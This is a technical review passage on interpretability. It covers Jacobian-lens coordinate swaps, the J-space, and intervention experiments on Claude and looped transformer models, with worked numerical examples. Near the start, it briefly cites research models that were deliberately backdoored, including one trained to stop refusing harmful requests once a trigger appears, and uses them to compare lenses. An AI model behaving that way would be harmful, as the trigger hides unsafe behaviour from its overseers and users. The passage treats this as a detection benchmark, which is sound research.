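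Researchers can also use patching to read an activation. Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) copies an activation from a source run into a base run on another prompt, written so that the model will put the activation's content into words. The experimenter uses the base run only to learn about the source run.

No lens is best in every case. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model to bring up whales whenever a trigger appears, then used several methods to read the average difference between its activations and the original model's on ordinary text. The highest-ranked whale word came 131st with the logit lens, 107th with Patchscopes, 22nd with the J-lens and 2nd with the J++-lens. For another model, trained to stop refusing harmful requests after a trigger, the logit lens ranked refusal words higher than either Jacobian lens did.

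### Exchanging two coordinates

To replace concept s with concept t, Gurnee and colleagues make the two lens vectors the columns of a matrix, V = [v_s v_t], and compute

c = V†h,

where V† is the pseudoinverse of V. The two entries of c are the amounts of v_s and v_t that together come closest to h. If σ exchanges these entries, the patched activation is

h + V(σ(c) − c).

The part of h perpendicular to both vectors stays the same. An optional factor makes the swap stronger.

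Take v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 0.4, 5).

1. Only v_t has a second coordinate, so 0.8c_t = 0.4 and c_t = 0.5.
2. The first coordinate requires c_s + 0.6 × 0.5 = 2, so c_s = 1.7.
3. After the exchange, 0.5v_s + 1.7v_t = (1.52, 1.36, 0).
4. The third coordinate is unchanged, so the patched activation is (1.52, 1.36, 5).

The next table keeps h and v_s fixed and changes only v_t.

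| v_t | c_s | c_t | Patched activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.7 | 0.5 | (1.52, 1.36, 5) |
| (0, 1, 0), perpendicular to v_s | 2 | 0.4 | (0.4, 2, 5) |
| (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.3 | 0.5 | (−0.88, 1.84, 5) |
| (1.2, 1.6, 0), twice the first | 1.7 | 0.25 | (2.29, 2.72, 5) |

When v_t is perpendicular to v_s, c_s is the inner product of h and v_s, which is 2. In the first row, v_t contributes 0.3 to the first coordinate, which leaves 1.7 for v_s. The amount of "spider" in an activation therefore depends on whether we exchange it for "ant" or "crab".

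The formula simplifies to

h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s),

so the swap moves the activation along a single direction, the difference between the lens vectors. It moves towards t only if c_s is larger than c_t. If t is already the stronger of the two, the same patch strengthens s, and if the two coordinates are equal, nothing happens.

When the lens vectors have equal length, as in the first three rows, the swap reflects h in the hyperplane perpendicular to v_t − v_s, so the patched activation has the same length as h. The swap also exchanges the activation's inner products with the two lens vectors, which in the first row change from 2 and 1.52 to 1.52 and 2. Neither property holds in the last row, where v_t is longer.

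The two numbers both come from the activation that the experimenter is changing, so the swap needs no source run. Otherwise it works like any other patch. It fits the general formula h_b + Π(h_s − h_b), where Π = VV† projects onto the plane of the two lens vectors and a constructed activation, Vσ(c), replaces h_s.

An ordinary patch copies a value that the model produced on some input, but a swap has no source run. It gives "ant" the coordinate that "spider" had, and the model might never give "ant" that value on its own. The experimenter also has no source-run output to compare with, and so has to predict the right answer from the meaning of the words, such as six legs instead of eight. For the same reason, Tanyel and Ayvaz's comparison with the whole-state effect has no reference value unless the experimenter also runs a prompt about ants.

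### Writing with a gradient

A lens vector is an averaged gradient. To first order, adding δ at layer ℓ raises token t's score before the final normalisation by v_tᵀδ on average, so v_t is a reading direction. In the swap, however, the lens vectors are the columns of V, and the patch writes along them. It reads the coordinates with the rows of V†, which are (1, −0.75, 0) and (0, 1.25, 0) in the worked example.

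People usually add a gradient to an activation because, among changes of the same length, a change along the gradient raises the score most. The direction that raises it most depends on how we measure length. Murphy and Brostow (2026) show in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that if we rewrite a layer in other coordinates, so that every activation h becomes Mh, and adjust the later layers to match, each lens vector v becomes M⁻ᵀv. Here M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of M's inverse. Inner products between lens vectors and activations stay the same, but the angles between lens vectors generally change unless M is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with uniform scaling.

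Suppose we double the second coordinate of every activation in the worked example. Then h becomes (2, 0.8, 5) and v_t becomes (0.6, 0.4, 0), while v_s stays the same. The lens scores are still 2 and 1.52, but the coordinates along the lens vectors are now c_s = 0.8 and c_t = 2. Swapping them gives (2.48, 0.32, 5), which is (2.48, 0.16, 5) in the old units. The swap now raises the score of s from 2 to 2.48, whereas before the rescaling it lowered the score to 1.52, even though the network computes the same function.

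The normalisation steps in a transformer give some reason to prefer the model's own coordinates, and Murphy and Brostow's experiments give another. They fitted a rotation between the lens vectors of two language models on 6,000 words, then used it to map the vectors for 300 other words from the first model to the second. These vectors steered the second model 92% as well as those produced by an unrestricted linear map. If training stretched the axes arbitrarily in each model, a rotation should do much worse. So the angles between lens vectors seem to reflect something that different models learn, but this doesn't establish that a model writes "ant" along the lens vector for "ant".

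*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* predicts that errors in the lens will matter more for interventions than for reading. A slightly wrong vector can still rank the right word near the top, but a patch along that vector also adds its error to the activation. Removing a concept along such a vector would leave some of the concept behind.

### The J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has coordinates, so an activation can be written as a weighted sum of lens vectors in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues limit the choice by allowing only k vectors and no negative weights. The J-space at a layer is the set of activations that equal such a sum. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in this set, which they approximate with a search algorithm, gradient pursuit.

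Despite its name, the J-space is a union of cones, one for each choice of k tokens, and not a linear subspace. Suppose the only lens vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). With k = 1, the J-space consists of the positive halves of the two axes. It contains (3, 0) and (0, 4) but not their sum, (3, 4), and the nearest point to that sum in the J-space is (0, 4). With k = 2, the J-space is the whole quadrant between the axes and includes (3, 4).

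The definition also excludes negative amounts, which can change the nearest point. With k = 1, the nearest point to (−3, 1) is (0, 1), but it would be (−3, 0) if negative amounts were allowed. The formula in the paper's appendix measures distance by projecting onto the full span of the chosen vectors, which allows negative amounts, so it matches the definition only when none of the amounts is negative.

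Gurnee and colleagues call the choice of k, the number of lens vectors used, somewhat arbitrary and usually keep it at 25 or below. In *J-Space*, they added lens vectors one at a time until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would. The median number in the middle layers was about 25. With k at 25, the J-space component accounts for at most about 10% of the variance in the activations.

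The swap uses neither k nor the rule against negative amounts. A published figure for how strongly "spider" is present could therefore be the activation's inner product with the word's lens vector, the word's coordinate in a swap with one other word, or its coefficient in a sparse sum over the whole vocabulary. In the worked example, the first two are 2 and 1.7, and the third depends on the other lens vectors.

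### What averaging selects

An average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them. Ostrow and colleagues ask which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1, they split the strength of the averaged response into three factors:

‖J_ℓ v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v).

The magnitude a is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on the final layer at later tokens. The lag coherence ρ_τ is 1 if the effect points the same way at each of those tokens, and smaller if the effects partly cancel. The context coherence ρ_c similarly measures agreement across contexts. The lens gives the most weight to directions for which the product of these three quantities is large.

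The table shows four invented directions, with two contexts and two later tokens in each. All effects lie along one output direction, so a sign is enough to show which way each effect points.

| Effects in context 1 | Effects in context 2 | a | ρ_τ | ρ_c | Weight in the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, −3 | 3, −3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 3 | −3, −3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
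| 3, 3 | −1, −1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The second and third directions have three times the effect of the first in every case, but the lens gives them no weight. The fourth has the same weight as the first, yet in context 2 a patch along it pushes the output the opposite way from what the lens predicts. So the lens can miss a concept that the model uses differently in different contexts, or give it a misleading vector.

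Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers trained on artificial sequences with three hidden variables. When the variables differed in how long they persisted, the strongest directions of the lens matched them in the predicted order. When they differed in how fast they cycled, which changes the lag coherence, the order was right in every training run at one layer and in all but one run at the other layer. The predictions for context coherence were less accurate, and a variable predicted to have a coherence of 0 had a much higher value in the transformers. Ostrow and colleagues have not tested whether the theory predicts the order of directions in a real language model.

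The vectors used in a swap are mixtures of these directions. If σᵢ are the singular values of J_ℓ, with input directions xᵢ and output directions yᵢ, then

v_t = Σ σᵢ (yᵢᵀu_t) xᵢ.

Suppose there are two such directions, with singular values 10 and 1, and that two tokens have the unembedding vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) along y₁ and y₂. Their lens vectors are then (6, 0.8) and (6, −0.8) along x₁ and x₂. The cosine similarity is −0.28 between the unembedding vectors and 0.97 between the lens vectors. Adding either lens vector to an activation mostly adds the component they share, (6, 0). A swap moves the activation along their difference, (0, −1.6), so the shared component cancels.

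The theory also includes a proof that a direction selected by averaging can account for any share of the variance in the activations. Ostrow and colleagues note that the J-space's share of at most 10% is consistent with this, as any other share would be.

Some proposed lenses give later tokens alternating weights instead of equal ones, to pick out information that changes quickly, such as syntax. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* proposes keeping only the pairs of positions with the largest Jacobians. Either change would generally change the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", so swapping the two words would produce a different activation than with the original lens.

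## What lens-coordinate swaps have shown

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests whether Claude models reason with the concepts that the J-lens displays by swapping an activation's coordinates along two words' lens vectors. In many cases, the model then answered as if the prompt had been about the second word. How to interpret this result depends on the controls, because lens vectors are themselves derived from effects on the output.

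Gurnee and colleagues usually swap at every token position over a band of middle layers, so the intervention is much larger than a patch at a single site. Their "clamped" swap holds the coordinates at their new values, because a second exchange at the next layer would largely undo the first. They number layers from 0 to 100 by depth, and their main model is Claude Sonnet 4.5. They interpret the results through global workspace theory, a neuroscientific account of conscious access, but take no position on whether the models have experiences.

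### Changing an unspoken step

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model must identify the animal as a spider. The word "spider" appears in the J-lens at middle layers, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the lens coordinates for "spider" and "ant" changes the top prediction from 8 to 6. The table lists this example and three others.

| Task | Words swapped | Output before | Output after |
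|---|---|---|---|
| count the legs of the animal that spins webs | spider, ant | 8 | 6 |
| finish a couplet whose first line ends in "night" | fight, light | "coming fight" | "morning light" |
| give the opposite of "small" in Chinese | big, long | the Chinese word for "big" | the Chinese word for "long" |
| repeat or switch a choice after a good outcome | repeat, switch | A | B |

In the couplet, the swap also changed the word before the rhyme, so the planned rhyme influences earlier words. In the Chinese example, the swapped words were English. The last task has only two possible answers, so a patch that just disrupts the model could change the answer. After a bad outcome, the reverse swap turned B into A. This rules out a general push towards B, but the patch could still be disrupting the model.

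A larger test used 50 factual questions with an unspoken intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues swapped each intermediate concept with a random one from the same category, and counted a success only if the answer matching the new concept became the top prediction. The success rate was 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. If each question counts as one trial, the 95% intervals are about 40% to 67% for Haiku and 56% to 81% for the other two, so the test doesn't establish that the larger models respond better to the swap.

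### One swap, sixteen questions

If later layers read "France" from its lens coordinate, one swap should change the answer to every question about France. Swapping "France" and "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four question templates and twelve ordered pairs of words in each category. The answer that fit the swapped-in word became the top prediction in 76 of the 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

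Swaps of countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, accounting for more than half of the 76 successes. Swaps of months sometimes worked, swaps of animals rarely did, and swaps of number words never did at normal strength. Swaps were more likely to succeed when the activation already had a high cosine similarity with the original word's lens vector.

This pattern follows partly from the formula. The swap moves the activation by (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s), so it does little when the original concept has a small coordinate. In most failures the model still gave the original answer, and the new answer often appeared further down the ranking, as we would expect if the swap changed the activation too little. A failed swap is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

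The extra successes at double strength come from less natural states. In the earlier worked example, an ordinary swap turns the coordinates 1.7 and 0.5 into 0.5 and 1.7. Doubling the change gives −0.7 and 2.9, but the definition of the J-space doesn't allow negative amounts.

For number words, Gurnee and colleagues give two possible explanations. The model may compute with small integers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that differ from the lens vectors for their names.

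The country results also have a simpler explanation than a series of lookups. The lens vector for "China" might raise the scores of "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia", and the wording of the question might then favour the one that fits. Ruling this out requires a question whose answer is not already associated with the swapped word.

### Whether the vector already contains the answer

For the arithmetic prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens shows 21, then 42, then the answer, 49, at successively later layers. Gurnee and colleagues swapped each step in Sonnet 4.5 over the upper half of the layers.

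| Swap | Answer it implies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 21 and 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 becomes the top prediction |
| 42 and 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the top prediction |
| "doubled" and "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the top prediction |
| 7 and another number | depends on the number | more probable, but not the top prediction |
| 4 or 17 and another number | depends on the number | almost none |

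Swapping in 63 produces 133 or 70, depending on which number it replaces. A vector that only promoted words associated with 63 would not do this, so the later layers seem to calculate with the new value. This is the paper's best evidence that a swap can change a step of a computation, though it comes from a single prompt. Swapping 4 and 17 failed, which suggests that the first addition happens outside the J-space.

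For the factual questions, the researchers tested whether swapping in an intermediate such as "ant" works only because its lens vector overlaps with the one for the answer, "6", so that the swap also adds some "6". If so, swapping the intermediates and swapping the answers should take effect at the same depth. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediates took effect a median of about 17% earlier.

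This control rules out an effect that depends only on the answer's own lens vector. The vector for "ant" could still carry information about six legs along a direction that the lens vector for "6" does not capture at early layers. This is a realistic concern for numeric answers because the number-word swaps failed.

A more direct check is possible. To first order, the swap of "spider" and "ant" should change the average score of "6" by

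(c_s − c_t) v₆ᵀ(v_ant − v_spider),

before the final normalisation. A value near zero would mean that the swap adds little "6" directly. A large value would not prove that the model skips the intermediate step, but it would show how much of the effect was already present in the lens vectors.

Gurnee and colleagues also found the order of the arithmetic steps without using lens vectors to intervene. For the same prompt in Opus 4.5, they averaged activations over many prompts with a given intermediate value, subtracted the average for the true value, and added the difference at one layer. Changing 21 this way flipped the answer only around layer 71, changing 42 only around layer 79, and changing 49 only in the last few layers. These depths match the layers at which the J-lens first shows each number, so the ordering is unlikely to be an artefact of the lens.

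### Splitting a concept vector

A successful swap shows that lens vectors can control an answer, but other directions that represent the same concept might control it equally well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each intermediate concept without the lens. For example, to build the vector for China, they averaged activations over prompts that imply the country through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all the intermediate concepts.

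They approximated this concept vector as a sum of 25 lens vectors with non-negative weights. This sum, the vector's J-space part, typically explained 10% to 15% of the variance, and they treated the rest as a remainder. They swapped concepts along each part in 90 two-step questions.

| What the swap exchanges | Answers that changed as intended |
|---|---|
| lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| J-space parts of the two concept vectors | 61% |
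| remainders | 28% |
| remainders, with the concept's lens coordinates clamped | 6% |

The J-space part is the smaller part of the vector but has by far the larger effect. This doesn't follow directly from how the lens works, because the lens vector for "China" measures a tendency to say "China", while the test measures whether the model gives an answer such as "Beijing".

However, lens vectors are averaged gradients, so a sum of 25 of them favours directions to which later layers respond strongly and consistently, while the remainder includes directions that may barely affect those layers. A useful comparison would split the same concept vectors using directions that have equally strong average effects on the output but correspond to no particular word. If the resulting parts worked as well as the lens parts, the advantage would come from the model's sensitivity to those directions rather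 than from any special role for words.

The percentages also depend on the number of lens vectors allowed, since a higher limit would move more of the concept from the remainder into the J-space part. Even with 25, the remainder can overlap with the lens vectors of thousands of other tokens.

For the last row, the researchers fixed the lens coordinates for the tokens in the concept's J-space part and for the word that names the concept at their values from the normal run. The drop from 28% to 6% indicates that swapping the remainders works mostly by causing later layers to change these coordinates.

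But clamping the J-space signal also keeps the evidence for the original concept in place. Suppose the model answers China if 2j + r is positive and France if it is negative, where j is the J-space signal, r is the remainder's signal, and each is 1 for China and −1 for France. Swapping only r from China to France gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the answer is still China. If later layers then change j to match, the total becomes −3 and the answer switches to France. Clamping j prevents that switch, so the success rate can be near zero even though the remainder contributes directly to the decision.

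In a similar test, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping "soccer" and "rugby" made it name rugby. Here the concept vectors came from prompts such as "Tell me about rugby", and the J-space part, a sum of 16 lens vectors, accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. A trial succeeded if the new word reached the top five predictions. The success rate was 88% with lens vectors, 59% with the J-space parts, and 5% with the remainders. Under a clamp, the success rate with the remainders fell to zero.

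In this test the researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size, which strengthens the J-space part nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. For example, suppose a concept vector is (0.25, 0.97), where the first coordinate is the J-space part, and the output is twice the first coordinate plus the second. The J-space part then contributes 0.5 to the output and the remainder contributes 0.97. After both parts are scaled to length 1, they contribute 2 and 1. The 59% and 5% therefore reflect how sensitive the model is to equal-sized changes in each part, not how much each part contributes in a normal run.

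The naming test is also closer to the way lens vectors are defined, because it measures whether the model says the word itself.

### What the swaps leave unchanged

Gurnee and colleagues also argue that the model needs the J-space to report a fact or reason flexibly with it, but not to use it in routine text processing. They tested this with eight short passages that never named the language they were written in, though the model could recognise it. In the example below, the passage is in Spanish and the swap exchanges "Spanish" and "French".

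| Task | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| name the language | Spanish | French |
| name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| say "hello" in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
| name the currency used before the euro | peseta | franc |
| continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| say whether the passage switches language partway, with a French sentence inserted | yes | yes |

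The answers to the first four tasks changed to match the swap in nearly every trial, while the answers to the last two hardly changed. The language's name appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all conditions, so there was something to swap in each.

However, the researchers swapped the coordinates only at the tokens of the question, so the model can continue the passage by attending directly to its unchanged Spanish words. The result shows that the continuation doesn't depend on the "Spanish" coordinate at the question, but a swap inside the passage might affect it.

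A test on line lengths avoided this problem by swapping at every position. It used eleven passages with line breaks at a regular width, and swapped the coordinates for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. When asked for the line length of one passage, the model answered 46 before the swap and 65 after it, close to the 66 that an exact exchange would give. When asked for the first letter of the count, it answered F before the swap and S after it. But when it continued the text, it broke the line at the same place with or without the swap.

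Number words almost never appeared in the J-lens during continuation. With hardly any "forty-six" to exchange, the swap probably changed little. The result supports the claim that the model keeps the count for line breaks outside these lens coordinates, but it doesn't show what would happen if the coordinates were active and a swap overwrote them. Testing that would require a continuation task in which the concept is active at every position where the swap acts.

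In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the activation's components along the ten most active lens vectors at each token, excluding vectors for words the model was about to say. Doing this over a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but left sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions essentially unaffected. Performance also fell on translation and summarisation, where the altered Sonnet 4.5 did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5. The removal had less effect on mathematics problems when the model wrote out its working, which fits the idea that written steps can replace steps held in the J-space.

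The same coordinate can have different roles at different depths. One prompt mentioned croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, then asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one. Across 63 such items, removing the implied concept's coordinate at layers 38 to 54 had little effect when the model was asked to name the concept, but made it about five times as likely to name the concept when it was supposed to avoid it. Removing the coordinate at layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to name the concept under either instruction. A swap over a wide band of layers combines these roles, so its result doesn't show which one changed the answer.

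### Other lenses and longer words

In all three Claude models, swaps worked better with J-lens vectors than with logit lens or tuned lens vectors. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate answer also changed the output distribution about twice as much. The J-lens already had an advantage over both alternatives when it was averaged over only ten text passages.

As with the directions that DAS learns, a larger effect doesn't prove that a direction is the one the model uses. The J-lens averages over the model's own sensitivities, so we should expect its vectors to have large effects. Gurnee and colleagues also varied how they computed the gradients and found mostly similar results, though holding the attention pattern fixed sometimes made the vectors more effective.

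The template lens is a better check on whether a successful swap requires a direction chosen for its effect on the output, because it uses average activations and no gradients. On the original 50 questions, swaps with template vectors succeeded slightly less often than swaps with the J-lens. On another set of questions, template vectors did slightly better than the J-lens for concepts with single-token names. Successful swaps therefore don't require such a direction, although template vectors still reflect what the model is about to say.

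Template vectors also worked for longer names. On a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" changed the answer from Russian to German. The J-lens has vectors only for fragments of these names, and swapping those did not work. In a test of 112 swaps, the J-lens did much worse on concepts with longer names, while the template lens did about equally well on shorter and longer names.

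Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this limit to single tokens explains some of their failed swaps. They also acknowledge that the lens gives an unordered list of concepts. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three relate, so exchanging one word can't test whether the model represents a relation between them. The researchers also can't predict which new tasks will depend on the J-space.

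### Models that repeat their layers

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) repeated the experiments on two models that apply the same layers several times. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times and is trained so that the state at the end of every loop can be read as a prediction. Huginn-0125 runs a core of four layers a variable number of times (16 in these experiments) and receives the encoded input again at each repetition. It is trained only on its final output.

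A single lens aimed at the final layer worked poorly in both models. In Ouro, it showed mostly punctuation during the first three loops. Wang and Reid therefore fitted separate lenses that end at different loops or repetitions. In Ouro, interventions had to continue through all the remaining loops, because each loop tends to rebuild the original content. In Huginn, interventions had an effect only within about two repetitions of the lens's endpoint.

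Interventions redirected concepts that Huginn had computed itself into its spoken answer 98% of the time. But when the researchers injected a new concept and asked Huginn to report it, it failed in all 97 trials, whereas Ouro could report injected concepts. So a model can't always report the contents of a direction on request, even if that direction controls its answers. The two models differ in architecture and training as well as in how they treat intermediate states, so the comparison doesn't establish why only Ouro succeeded.

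On two-step questions, swapping separately built concept vectors changed only 5 of Huginn's 90 answers as intended. This may reflect the model's limited ability more than a fault in the method, because a swap can't redirect an intermediate step that the model never takes. For example, when asked which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002, Huginn answered the euro, and "Italy" hardly appeared in its J-space.

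Another experiment helps explain why interventions fade in Huginn, which receives its input again at each repetition. Wang and Reid replaced that input with the input from a prompt that differed by one word. The final answer switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when the replacement began at repetition 12, and the old answer faded within about two repetitions. So the model keeps recomputing its content from the input, which would undo a change made only to its internal state.

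The comparison with the Claude results isn't exact, because Wang and Reid scale every lens vector to length 1, which changes the coordinates that a swap exchanges. They also warn against trusting null results from a single direction. In one of their tests, removing one lens direction had no effect, but removing ten did.

### The same direction in other models

Murphy and Brostow tested whether lens directions work outside the model they come from. They took the difference between the lens vectors for "elephant" and "dog" in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, and rotated it into the activation space of Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that also processes images. They fitted the rotation on 1,446 other words. Adding the rotated vector to the model's activations for a photo of a dog changed its answer from "dog" to "elephant", and the effect was confined to the part of the image where they added it.

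Swapping "dog" and "elephant" would move an activation along the same difference, so the direction seems to reflect more than a peculiarity of one model. But Murphy and Brostow set the size of the change with a strength calibrated on other classes of object, rather than taking it from the activation's own coordinates. They also measured whether the model names the object itself, so the experiment doesn't test a further inference like the one from "ant" to six legs.
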